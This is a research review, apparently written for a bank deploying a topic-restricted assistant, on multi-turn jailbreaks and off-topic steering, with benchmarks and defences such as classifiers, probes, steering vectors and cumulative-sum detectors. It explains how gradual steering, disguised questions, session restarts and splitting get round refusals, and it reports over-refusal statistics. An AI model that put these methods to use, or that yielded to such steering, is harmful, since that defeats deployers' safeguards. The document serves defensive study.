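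The results for mild repetition deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Repeating mild questions without escalating raised the success rate to 96% on Qwen2 and 46% on Llama-3. Li and colleagues also report how much each schedule gained, and if those figures are simple differences, both models started at about zero. The increase looks like an effect of accumulation, though the text that accumulated was mildly malicious rather than arbitrary.

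The experiments also compared seven pacing schedules that had the same number of steps and the same final level of malice, and never stepped back down. Depending on the schedule, final success ranged from 20% to 96% on Llama-3 and from 10% to 100% on Qwen2. The best schedule for Llama-3 reached only 28% on Qwen2. Pacing therefore seems to matter a great deal, but in a different way for each model.

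Some of that spread may be variation between runs. An evenly paced rise reached 68% on Llama-3 in this test, while the rising order reached 82% in the previous one. The two set-ups may have differed, but a gap that large is a reason not to rely heavily on any single result.

The order and pacing tests are also difficult to apply to gradual steering, because Li and colleagues' catalogue lists their underlying method as one whose harmful intent can be detected from a single message. Its later steps presumably look unacceptable even on their own, so a turn-by-turn classifier might stop many of these conversations. The first experiment, in which the conversations began with safe subjects, is closer to what a bank would face.

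### How much the extra tries explain

Studies that only compare one turn with several can't separate the explanations. *AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated attack, reports success rates of 35% in one turn and 86% in five. Five independent tries at 35% would succeed about 88% of the time. The tries probably weren't independent, given what happened with repeated rephrasing, but the two figures alone are not evidence for the paper's suggestion that long interactions erode a model's defences.

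Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, dealt with this by running five published attacks under common limits. They first gave each attack its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then allowed at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and no fresh starts. Separately, they replaced each attack's own judge with a stricter rule under which three judges all had to agree that it had succeeded. These are the results for GPT-4o on 159 harmful requests:

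| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74% | 79% | 65% | 67% |
| X-Teaming | 88% | 72% | 73% | 60% |
| Chain of Attack | 93% | 81% | 49% | 45% |
| ActorBreaker | 65% | 31% | 43% | 20% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 87% | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Some attacks depend heavily on their search budget. When the budget shrank, ActorBreaker, which can switch to a different framing when one fails, lost between 20 and 36 points across the four models tested. X-Teaming, which can restart with a new plan, lost between 16 and 31. Crescendo, the most straightforwardly gradual method, barely changed on any of the models, so it needed the least searching, at least once it had ten exchanges.

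The judges mattered even more. Foot-In-The-Door, the escalation method in Li and colleagues' first experiment, fell from an 87% success rate on GPT-4o to 18% when three judges had to agree. Li and colleagues reported 71% on the same model, but that figure isn't necessarily inflated to the same degree because they used a different judge, which scored replies from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or above as a success.

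Li and colleagues used the same judge for all three approaches, so a lenient judge can't by itself explain why escalation did best. Leniency could still have exaggerated the gap, because an escalating conversation produces many partial answers on neighbouring subjects that the judge might count as successes, whereas flat refusals are hard to misjudge.

Because of differences like these, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks. It recommends that researchers report the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation is reset between tries, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed task.

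Restarting a conversation and trying again seems to raise the success rate considerably. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns. The scripts don't react to the model's replies, so repeat runs of a script differ only by chance. On Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the scripts succeeded in one run and 94% succeeded at least once in ten. Llama Guard judged success, and it agreed with human raters 93% of the time on a sample of that model's replies.

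In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, ten rephrasings within one conversation added between 2 and 6 points. The MultiBreak scripts were much stronger to begin with, but the difference would also make sense if earlier refusals make later ones more likely, because a new session removes those refusals from the model's context. If so, a bank's limit on retries within a session would do little unless it also carried over to the user's next session.

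### Learning from the model's replies

Search gives a user more tries and also lets them learn from each reply. Zhang and colleagues studied this by replacing parts of Crescendo with parts from the other attacks. Changing how the attack wrote its messages reduced success the most. Changing the rules for repairing a refused message, and for deciding whether to continue, retry or start again, had more moderate effects.

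Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks with the highest success rates under these controls, write each message based on the conversation so far, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference in success rates. That is plausible, but the message writers also differ in other ways. The result shows that the content of the messages matters, but not that their order does.

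Li and colleagues tested adaptation more directly by building three versions of X-Teaming with the same limits on turns and retries. A version that followed one fixed plan succeeded on 54% of requests to GPT-4o. A version in which a language model considered the whole conversation and chose among several plans succeeded on 82%. On the other three models, the gains were between 20 and 23 points. Some of the improvement may come from having several plans rather than from using the model's replies. Still, the fixed plan succeeded often enough to suggest that adapting to the model helps but is often unnecessary.

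If an attack relies on feedback, a defender can try to distort that feedback. *D-Judge* (2026) rewrites a model's replies, keeping their meaning, so that the attacker's scoring system gives the wrong score for the attack's progress. Rewriting only the first reply substantially reduced attack success, because the attacker then based later messages on a misleading score. This supports the search explanation for automated attacks that score every reply. A student who wants an essay would be harder to mislead, because they can see whether the assistant has written one.

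Li and colleagues also varied the number of framings that another attack could try, from one to five. Success rose with the number of framings but gradually levelled off. Removing the planned chain of intermediate steps within each framing reduced success more than limiting the number of framings did, so trying more framings didn't make up for a badly constructed conversation.

### How much of the conversation the last request needs

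If accumulation were the main cause, removing the early part of a successful conversation should usually make it fail. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested this in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, using conversations produced by two automated attacks. They deleted the earliest messages, sent the rest unchanged in a new session, and let the model write new replies. They looked for the shortest run of final messages that was about as successful as the full conversation.

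On average, about half of the messages were enough for an attack to succeed. For 111 successful five-turn conversations from X-Teaming, the last 51% sufficed, or between two and three messages. More than half of the successful two-turn conversations worked with the final message alone. Unfinished attacks succeeded more often when they resumed with less of the earlier conversation, which suggests that extra history could hinder them.

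The measure probably somewhat underestimates how much history is needed. It takes the shortest sequence that works, and models' replies vary, so a lucky run with only one or two messages would count. But it would take a lot of luck to bring the average down to half.

Wei and colleagues note that the deleted turns may still have been necessary for discovering the later messages. This fits the search explanation well, since early turns may do more to show the attacker what to ask next than to make the model more compliant. But about half of each conversation still needed the earlier messages, so organisation and some accumulation may also contribute.

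In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewrote 537 successful conversations as single messages in three formats. All three formats did better than the original conversations on one model, Mistral 7B, and somewhat worse on another, Llama-3-70B. This result counts against any version of accumulation that requires a long exchange, because the rewritten messages contained none of the model's earlier replies. It is compatible with organisation, since a single message can preserve the sequence of requests. It also doesn't rule out search, because people had already done the searching when they produced the original conversations.

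Song and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, but their comparison favours multi-turn conversations from the start. They compared multi-turn conversations with single-turn prompts for the same harmful goals and found that the gap in success grew with the number of turns. In some categories of harm, six-turn conversations did up to 45 points better. However, a different program had written the single-turn prompts, and the collection included only multi-turn conversations that had already succeeded against most of a group of test models.

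A smaller test in the same paper avoids the selection problem. Song and colleagues had their system extend 50 new harmful requests into conversations, without keeping only the successful ones.

| Model | Single turn | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 21% | 15% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 8% | 15% | 17% |

Multi-turn conversations did better on all three models, but the gains were modest, and on Llama the longer conversations did worse than the shorter ones. The program that wrote the conversations was trained mainly on ones of two to six turns, so the longer ones may simply have been less well written. Still, these results don't show refusals steadily weakening as the number of turns grows.

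Pure accumulation is the least supported of the three explanations. Building up related text does seem to help, but length alone doesn't explain the Vicuna results, the conversations that worked after losing half their messages, or those that worked as a single message. Organisation and search are better supported, but they are hard to separate because attackers usually find a well-organised sequence by searching.

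A cap on session length would therefore help the bank slow down users who are still looking for a way around the restriction, but it would do little to stop users who already know a short workaround, perhaps because someone posted it online.

### Whether newer models behave the same way

The models in Li and colleagues' first two experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and several are small. Attacks have since become less successful in some comparable tests. With a small budget and three judges, Crescendo succeeded on 67% of requests to GPT-4o and 18% to GPT-5. X-Teaming succeeded on 25% of requests to GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues note that results for commercial models may reflect safeguards around the model as well as the model's own refusals.

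Wei and colleagues included several models from 2026. With five turns, X-Teaming succeeded on 81% of requests to Llama-3.3-70B, 47% to Gemini 3.8 Flash, 24% to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 14% to GPT-5.6 Luna. None of these is among the strongest models now available, and the success rates vary too widely for an average to be informative.

Neither study repeated the test of step order on the newer models, so we don't know whether order matters as much for them. It could matter more, since rising order had its clearest advantage on Llama-3, where neither alternative worked more than 48% of the time. On Qwen2 and Mistral, every order worked at least 90% of the time, so rising order could add little. But this pattern comes from seven old models, and Gemma and ChatGLM fit it only loosely.

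### Four ways to organise a request, and what a defender must see

Li and colleagues also reviewed 45 published methods and sorted them by how they spread a harmful goal across an interaction. A method can fit more than one category, and the categories differ in how much a classifier must observe.

- Dialogue escalation shapes the earlier conversation so that a later request seems acceptable, and detecting it usually takes session scope.
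- Strategy refinement plans or revises the route towards a fixed goal, and usually takes session scope too, although some of its methods give themselves away in a single message.
- Trajectory branching explores several related conversations and uses the results of one to guide the others, so a defender needs cross-session scope to link them.
- Session splitting divides the goal into harmless-looking parts, pursues them in separate sessions and combines the answers elsewhere, which also takes cross-session scope.

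Crescendo counts as both dialogue escalation and strategy refinement. About three quarters of the 45 methods stay within a single conversation, and all the ablations use methods from the first two categories. Li and colleagues found no implementations of branching or splitting that suited this kind of experiment, so their conclusions about what a defender must see in those cases come from reasoning about how the methods work.

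Li and colleagues conclude that safety checks confined to one turn are "structurally insufficient". That is convincing when a harmful goal is split into harmless parts, but topic restrictions are often easier to enforce against splitting. If the student splits a history essay into five questions about the First World War and asks each in a new session, each question is still off-topic for a bank. A check that compares each message and reply with the permitted subject could catch them without linking the sessions.

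## Tests of whether language models refuse off-topic requests

A bank choosing a model for its assistant will want to know how often the model answers off-topic questions. Most of the attacks in the previous section were meant to elicit harmful content, so the bank can learn little from their success rates about harmless requests, such as one for a history essay. Several research groups have measured off-topic refusal directly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions and a fixed method for scoring the replies.

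Because every model gets the same questions, a benchmark makes it easy to compare models, or one model before and after a change. But most of these tests change the subject abruptly, and the questions don't adapt to the model's replies.

### Plain and disguised questions

For OffTopicEval, Lei and colleagues built 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank's help desk, a hotel booking service and a medical scheduler, by giving general models the kind of detailed system prompt described earlier. They put three sets of questions to each assistant:

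- 50 permitted questions, which GPT-5 wrote and three people checked.
- 3,351 plain off-topic questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from astronomy to world religions.
- The same 3,351 questions in disguise. Llama-3.3 70B rewrote each one to resemble the assistant's ordinary work while still asking for the same answer.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of *A*, the share of permitted questions that the assistant accepts, and *R*, the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised questions:

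score = 2 × *A* × *R* / (*A* + *R*)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an assistant can't score well by refusing everything or by answering everything. Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.6% of permitted questions and refused 69.7% of plain and 4.2% of disguised ones. Its *R* is therefore 37.0%, and its score is 53.9, whereas the ordinary average of *A* and *R* would be 68.3. These are the English results for some of the models:

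| Model | Permitted, accepted | Plain, refused | Disguised, refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89 |
| Qwen-3 30B, reasoning version | 82.1% | 99.5% | 93.1% | 89 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77 |
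| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 54 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 24 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that all the models they evaluated are highly unsafe in this respect. That fairly describes most of the open models, but it is hard to reconcile with scores of 97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The newest models tested date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the results are probably a better guide to how much models can differ than to how well the best ones perform now.

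The paper's prose also gives conflicting averages for the share of plain off-topic questions that models miss, 12% in one place and about 36% in another. The twelve open models in the main English table miss an average of 30% of plain questions and 74% of disguised ones. The results for individual models are more useful than the averages because the models fail in very different ways.

Mistral 24B, for example, has a respectable score of 80 but refused more than a quarter of permitted questions. A bank with mostly honest customers might prefer Qwen-3 235B, which scored slightly lower because it is easier to fool. Claude 3.5 Haiku did far better on disguised questions than on plain ones. Perhaps the disguised questions resembled the manipulation described in the system prompt's warning, while a plain exam question looked harmless.

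Lei and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without reasoning. Five scored lower with reasoning, but the 4-billion-parameter version rose from 51 to 79 and the 30-billion-parameter version from 65 to 89. Their suggestion that reasoning makes a model more vulnerable, because it can lead the model to accept a disguised request, therefore doesn't hold generally.

Another model judged that 98.6% of the disguised questions kept the content of the original. But when Lei and colleagues had five models answer both the originals and the versions disguised for the bank's assistant, accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points lower on the disguised versions, and the two answers matched only 73% to 77% of the time. The rewriting must have altered some questions or distracted the models. A student who disguised a question this way might get an answer, but it would be wrong more often.

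Most models refused more of the disguised questions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Qwen-3 235B refused 29% in English, 40% in Chinese and 62% in Hindi. Lei and colleagues translated the disguises from English, which may have made them less convincing, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that models guard topics better in Hindi. Some models also refused more permitted questions in Hindi, including Mistral 24B, which accepted fewer than half.

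### Which parts of the system prompt matter

Lei and colleagues tested five open models while adding the eight sections of the system prompt one at a time. Llama-3.3 refused 18% of plain off-topic questions with only the first section, 33% with four sections and 73% with five. Adding the fifth section also clearly raised refusals in the other four models, on plain questions, disguised ones or both. Mistral 24B's refusal rate on disguised questions rose from 31% to 72%.

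The fifth section of the bank assistant's prompt contains the rules for resisting manipulation, including one to discard off-topic requests combined with banking questions. If the other prompts have the same layout, those rules had more effect than the preceding lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour. But the sections always came in the same order, so the rules might have less effect without those lists.

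More text didn't always help. With six sections, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of plain questions, but with all eight it refused 71%. Mistral 24B accepted 91% of permitted questions with one section and 72% with eight. Still, if a bank wrote only a short description of its assistant's role, the assistant could answer many more off-topic questions than the main results suggest.

### What happens later in a conversation

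The main test uses single messages, but Lei and colleagues also ran two small experiments with longer conversations. In the first, they gave a human resources assistant a disguised off-topic question that the model had previously accepted, then asked another off-topic question. The table shows how often five models refused an off-topic question on its own and after that exchange.

| Model | Plain, alone | Plain, after | Disguised, alone | Disguised, after |
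|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 53.0% | 68.9% | 2.8% |
| Phi-4 | 87.6% | 58.7% | 66.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.9% | 80.6% | 94.9% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9% | 99.3% | 92.9% | 29.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 97.7% | 99.1% | 74.2% | 23.3% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that one accepted off-topic question severely weakens a model's later refusals. Their results support this for disguised questions. For plain questions, Llama-3.3, Phi-4 and Qwen-3 got worse at refusing, but Mistral barely changed and Gemma improved slightly.

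The human resources assistant was also far from typical. In that role, Llama-3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions, compared with an average of 4% across all 21 roles. If both figures come from the same set-up, the other 20 assistants averaged about 1%, so their refusal rates could hardly have fallen further.

The experiment has no comparison in which the first question was permitted, so we can't tell whether the models became more compliant because they had answered an off-topic question or just because there had been an earlier exchange.

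The second experiment partly fills this gap. Lei and colleagues gave the bank's assistant a varying number of permitted questions before an off-topic one. With plain off-topic questions, Qwen-3 kept refusing about 99% of the time however many permitted questions came first. Gemma and Mistral changed their response in roughly 3% to 6% of cases. Llama-3.3 and Phi-4 refused less often initially, and their refusal rates fell further. The paper's text calls the off-topic questions in this test disguised, but the chart's caption calls them plain, which fits the high refusal rates better. With disguised questions, attacks succeeded more often as the number of permitted questions grew, most noticeably on Gemma.

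This is close to the control missing from the escalation experiments in the previous section. The small effect on plain questions for three of the five models fits the view that length alone has little effect. However, the evidence comes from only one assistant, and neither experiment tested gradual steering, because the conversation went straight to the off-topic question.

### Reminding the model of its rules

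Lei and colleagues also tried two reminders, which they attached to the end of every user message. The first tells the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and decide whether to respond. The second tells the model to reduce the user's message to the closest minimal question before deciding. The table gives the false refusal rate (FR) and the share of disguised questions that the model correctly refused (DR).

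| Model | No reminder: FR | No reminder: DR | System prompt reminder: FR | System prompt reminder: DR | Minimal question reminder: FR | Minimal question reminder: DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 63% | 2% | 73% | 2% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0% | 4% | 2% | 85% | 9% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 15% | 24% | 14% | 97% | 11% | 73% |
| Mistral 24B | 27% | 76% | 20% | 99% | 24% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 28% | 16% | 80% | 9% | 75% |
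| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3% | 37% | 43% | 94% | 18% | 71% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 26% | 18% | 63% | 69% | 7% | 19% |

A reminder is easy to add, and it worked very well on some models. Llama-3.3 went from refusing almost no disguised questions to refusing 85%, and it wrongly refused only about one more permitted question in a hundred. Lei and colleagues' claim that reminders strengthen refusal "without materially compromising helpfulness" is true of Llama-3.3 and GPT-5, but a bank using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the first reminder would turn away 43% of permitted questions. In Hindi, the same reminder cut Mistral 24B's acceptance of permitted questions from 67% to 19%.

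It isn't clear which part of the reminders caused the effect. They also require the model to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No", so it has to decide explicitly before it writes anything else. Lei and colleagues didn't test that instruction separately.

Reminders might be especially useful in long conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a study that found models drifted significantly from their original instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested reason is that the system prompt has less influence as other text builds up. A reminder attached to the newest message would stay near the end of that text, however long the conversation became.

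Lei and colleagues tested the reminders only on single questions, so we don't know whether they help against gradual steering. The second reminder has a weakness there, because if the student types "now do the same for the other side", the closest minimal version of that message still doesn't mention a war or an essay.

### Training on conversations with interruptions

A deployer could instead train the model on conversations in which the user changes the subject. In 2024, Sreedhar and colleagues had language models write 1,080 on-topic dialogues for CantTalkAboutThis, covering nine fields such as health, insurance and travel. For each dialogue, a model also wrote five distractors, off-topic user messages to insert after particular replies. In the training data, the assistant answers every distractor with the same stock refusal.

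The researchers kept the banking dialogues out of training and used them for testing. Before training, a model with 43 billion parameters deflected 23% of machine-written distractors and 10% of human-written ones. Training raised these figures to 99% and 75%. A second version, trained on dialogues written by a different model, deflected 95% of the human-written distractors. However, it wrongly refused about 3% of permitted messages, compared with 0.5% for the first version.

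Training also nearly removed the effect of a distractor's position. The untrained model engaged with 22% of distractors at the first turn and 86% at the ninth, while the trained model engaged with 0% and 2%. This is encouraging for long conversations, although the position test used only 20 of them.

The human-written test set is also small, with 100 distractors, and not all of them are off-topic in the ordinary sense. Two thirds of the machine-written distractors broke a rule about which subjects were allowed, but only a third of the human-written ones did. Many of the rest broke rules about tone or how the conversation should proceed. In one example, a customer closing an account asks how many pending transactions they have, which a bank might well want its assistant to answer.

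The dialogues don't include gradual steering, because each one stays on topic until the distractor. The model is therefore never tested after it has already answered several loosely related questions. A distractor about beaches near Miami may resemble one step of a steered conversation, but the test doesn't measure what happens if the model answers and the user steers further.

Fine-tuning can also make models refuse fewer off-topic questions. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 permitted and 1,000 off-topic questions from ten assistants. Afterward, Qwen-3 4B refused 3% of plain off-topic questions, down from 60%, and Gemma-3 27B refused 54%, down from 94%. However, Gemma-3 27B refused more disguised questions than before.

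Their method differed from Sreedhar and colleagues' in several ways, so the cause is uncertain. One possible cause is that they generated the model answers to permitted questions without a system prompt, which may have encouraged the models to answer as general assistants. A deployer who fine-tunes a model should at least test it again afterwards.

### Comparing ways to narrow a model

Yunis and colleagues tested a probe in addition to the training methods described earlier. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to determine whether to accept a request. It leaves the model unchanged.

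Circuit Breakers training has two aims, which we can write in terms of *v*, the model's original internal representation of a request, and *v*′, its representation after training:

- For permitted requests, make ‖*v*′ − *v*‖² small, so that the model goes on treating them as before.
- For excluded requests, make max(0, cos(*v*, *v*′)) small, so that the new representation is at a right angle to the old one or points further away.

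In one comparison, the model was allowed to do only mathematics and program execution. The training data included some kinds of excluded request but not others. These are the refusal rates for Mistral 7B:

| Method | Excluded, familiar kinds | Excluded, new kinds | Permitted, wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning | 99% | 52% | 0% |
| Preference training | 100% | 78% | 1% |
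| Circuit Breakers | 100% | 96% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 100% | 64% | 26% |
| Probe | 100% | 93% | 4% |

Every form of training worked almost perfectly on familiar kinds of excluded request. New kinds are a better test, because a bank can't anticipate everything its customers might ask. Circuit Breakers and the probe did best on new kinds, and of the two, the probe refused fewer permitted requests.

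The probe doesn't have that advantage in every setting. It wrongly refused 19% of permitted requests when the permitted work was a group of classification and text-generation tasks. Fine-tuning did worse on new kinds of excluded request in that setting, refusing 28% of them. This fits Yunis and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning needs varied examples, since the training data contained only two categories of excluded task, compared with six in the mathematics setting.

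Small changes in the length of training could make the results of Circuit Breakers vary widely, and the best settings differed between models. The trained model also often "refuses" by repeating the same fragment of text, which the researchers counted as a refusal. A bank would presumably need to detect the broken text and replace it with a polite message.

Delcourt, Baek and colleagues ran a smaller test on two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, that were supposed to answer only science and technology questions. Prompts were again unreliable, and fine-tuning only modestly reduced the models' accuracy on other subjects. Probes distinguished the two groups of questions with more than 90% accuracy at the best layers. These results support the findings about prompts and probes, but Delcourt and colleagues didn't replicate the results for Circuit Breakers. The two groups of exam questions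 are also much easier to define than the boundary of a bank's business.

Yunis and colleagues included a two-turn test, in which the model first completes a permitted task and then receives an excluded request. Circuit Breakers remained close to perfect on new kinds of excluded request when the permitted task was program execution. The probe became noticeably weaker when the permitted task was sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). One reason might be that the probe averages activations over the whole text, so the permitted exchange dilutes the signal from the excluded request. Ordinary turns could similarly hide an off-topic turn in a score averaged over a conversation.

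The second request is still an abrupt change of task, so the test doesn't measure gradual steering. A model that recognises a request for a poem after a film review as off-topic might not recognise when questions about inflation become questions about a war.

### Adjusting the model while it answers

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. To make one, researchers compare the model's internal activations for a wanted response and an unwanted one, average the difference over many examples, and add the result to the activations while the model is writing. (The name has nothing to do with gradual steering by a user.)

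In *EnSToM*, Suh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tried this with refusal as the desired response, using the banking dialogues from CantTalkAboutThis. On Llama 2 7B, a fixed steering vector raised refusal of distractors from 28% to 80%. But it also made the model more likely to refuse permitted messages, so the share of these it answered properly fell from 94% to 70%.

Their solution was to vary the strength of the push according to the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its predictions over possible next words. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours a few words and high when many seem plausible. At the 16th layer of Llama 2, distractors tended to produce lower entropy than permitted messages. Suh and colleagues therefore set the strength *C* from the entropy *H* as follows:

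*C* = 1.5 / (1 + e^(5(*H* − 7.5)))

At an entropy of 7.0, the strength is about 1.39, close to the maximum of 1.5. At 8.0, the strength is about 0.11, and the vector has little effect. With this adjustment, the model refused 71% of distractors and properly answered 90% of permitted messages. A more aggressive version refused 81% of distractors but properly answered only 75% of permitted messages. On a second small model, Ministral 8B, refusal of distractors rose from 25% to 63%, while proper answers to permitted messages fell from 98% to 91%.

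The method needs only 100 examples and no retraining, so it could suit a deployer with little data. But Suh and colleagues chose the layer and threshold by hand, and the best values differed between models. A threshold of 4 instead of 7.5 would have removed nearly all the benefit on Llama 2.

Lei and colleagues tried a simpler form of steering vector on the bank's assistant and the medical scheduler, with mixed results. For the bank's assistant, refusal of disguised questions rose from 24% to 45% on Qwen-3 4B, but only from 0% to 6% on Ministral 8B.

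In their main experiments, Suh and colleagues use single distractors rather than gradual steering. They attribute the difference in entropy to distractors not fitting the conversation, and report that the method can push the wrong way when the difference is subtle. The method may well struggle with gradual steering, which would probably produce many of these subtle cases because each message fits the conversation so far.

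### Giving the decision to a separate classifier

Models seem somewhat better at detecting an off-topic message when judging it is their only task. When Sreedhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to consider step by step whether a message stayed within the scenario, it detected 58% of the human-written distractors, compared with 53% when it was also carrying on the conversation. They considered the step-by-step check too slow for a live chat, but a smaller model that outputs only a label can be faster.

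According to its model card, *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, NVIDIA's Topic Control classifier is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a version of the CantTalkAboutThis dialogues. It reads the whole conversation and the deployer's rules before labelling the last user message.

NVIDIA tested the classifier on the 100 human-written distractors but didn't include a score in the model card. Sreedhar and colleagues trained a similar Llama model on the same kind of data to refuse distractors during conversation. It deflected 81% of the distractors and wrongly refused 0.5% of permitted messages. With only 100 distractors, the margin of error on the 81% figure is about 8 points either way.

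The classifier has session scope when it reads the whole conversation, but a deployer can easily lose this by sending it only part of the conversation. The sample code in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B Topic Control*, the download page for a packaged version of the model, sends only the rules and the current message. A developer who copied it unchanged would have only a turn-by-turn check. NVIDIA has since marked the package as no longer supported, though the model itself may still be.

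Even when it receives the full history, the classifier has been trained on conversations that stayed on topic until the distractor. It may therefore have learned to detect messages that clash with earlier ones, as well as messages that break the deployer's rules. In the test set, the messages that break the rules are also the ones that clash, but in gradual steering the latest message breaks the rules while fitting the conversation.

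*Don't Shoot The Breeze* (2026) describes a customer service classifier that explicitly uses the previous conversation as the standard for judging whether a new message continues the topic. It does this with a form of naive Bayes, the method behind early spam filters. The design is meant to handle long conversations and customers who return to something from several turns earlier. But it has the same weakness to gradual steering as the bank's rule that compares each message with the previous one.

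### Fixed questions and users who adapt

The English part of OffTopicEval contains 70,371 disguised questions, 3,351 for each of 21 assistants. If we treat the questions as independent, a refusal rate of 95% has a sampling error of less than 0.2 percentage points. But this precision applies only to questions like those in the test. They all come from one exam collection, one model disguised them all, and every model under test received the same versions. The precision doesn't extend to requests from a user who keeps rewording them after each refusal.

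After GPT-5 and Claude Opus scored well, Lei and colleagues further transformed a plain off-topic question and got each model to answer a coding question that its system prompt prohibited. They withheld the details for safety reasons and showed one success per model, so we don't know how many attempts it took or how often the attack would work. Still, the successes show that a determined user could get more off-topic answers than the refusal rates suggest.

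Yunis and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote an excluded request, keeping the versions that came closest to getting an answer. The probe resisted this attack best when the permitted task was sentiment analysis. For summarisation, preference training did better than fine-tuning followed by Circuit Breakers, which had been the strongest method against the other attacks on that task. A ranking of defences based on fixed questions may therefore change when the attacker can adapt.

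This test used only ten requests per dataset and two rounds of rewriting, and each rewritten request was still a single message. Yunis and colleagues conclude from all their attacks that none of the methods is close to perfect.

Benchmarks are therefore better for ruling models out than for approving them. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain off-topic questions, so a student using a bank's assistant built on it would rarely need to steer the conversation to get an off-topic answer.

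## Experiments with detectors that read the whole conversation

A detector that reads the whole conversation still has to combine many weak signs into one decision. It can score each turn and add up the scores, or use a neural network trained on examples to recognize steered conversations. Researchers tested both approaches in 2026, nearly always on attempts to elicit harmful content. Some detectors caught about nine attacks in ten, but at a bank, where attacks are rare, most of their alarms would probably be false.

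### Adding up small suspicions

The classic way to add up evidence is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. After each turn, the detector adds the turn's suspicion score to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, because ordinary turns also look slightly suspicious. The total never drops below zero, and the detector raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold:

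*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*), with an alarm when *S*ₜ ≥ *h*

Here *x*ₜ is the score for turn *t*, *k* is the allowance, *h* is the threshold, and the total starts at *S*₀ = 0.

Suppose the bank's classifier scores each turn from 0 to 1 according to how far it seems to be from banking, and flags any single turn that scores 0.50 or more. The bank adds a cumulative sum with an allowance of 0.20 and a threshold of 0.60. A student then has this conversation, with invented scores:

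| Turn | What the user asks | Score | Score minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which savings account pays most | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Whether inflation will eat up the interest | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Why prices rose so fast in the 1970s | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | How oil exporters contributed to that | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | To put all that into five paragraphs | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

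No turn reaches 0.50, but the total passes 0.60 at turn 5. If the detector runs before the assistant replies, the student doesn't get the essay.

Averaging the scores would not have worked. The average here is 0.32, and Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that a weighted average can never exceed the highest single-turn score. Twenty turns that each score 0.45 have the same average as one turn with that score.

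*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds the cumulative sum into a detector that reads the internal activations of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, before the model replies. The detector converts the activations into a risk score *r* and adds up log [*r* / (1 − *r*)], so a score of 0.99 adds about twice as much as a score of 0.90. When the total is high but below the threshold, a small network predicts how the next three turns would develop with an attacker and with an ordinary user. A large gap between the two predictions also triggers an alarm.

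On a collection of about 30,000 attacks, the full system caught 89% and wrongly flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. Without the cumulative sum, it caught 94% but wrongly flagged 13.8%. This difference makes sense because the allowance in the cumulative sum absorbs isolated suspicious turns.

Yan and colleagues emphasise that the alarm came on average 1.11 turns before the first harmful reply. They counted a reply as harmful if at least two of three classifiers labelled it so. When one classifier's label was enough, the alarm came on average 1.53 turns after the first harmful reply.

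They also cite a 1986 proof that no other rule with the same rate of false alarms detects a change faster. The proof assumes that the scores are independent and switch abruptly from one known pattern to another. Gradual steering violates both assumptions, because the scores rise slowly and the user chooses each message after reading the last reply.

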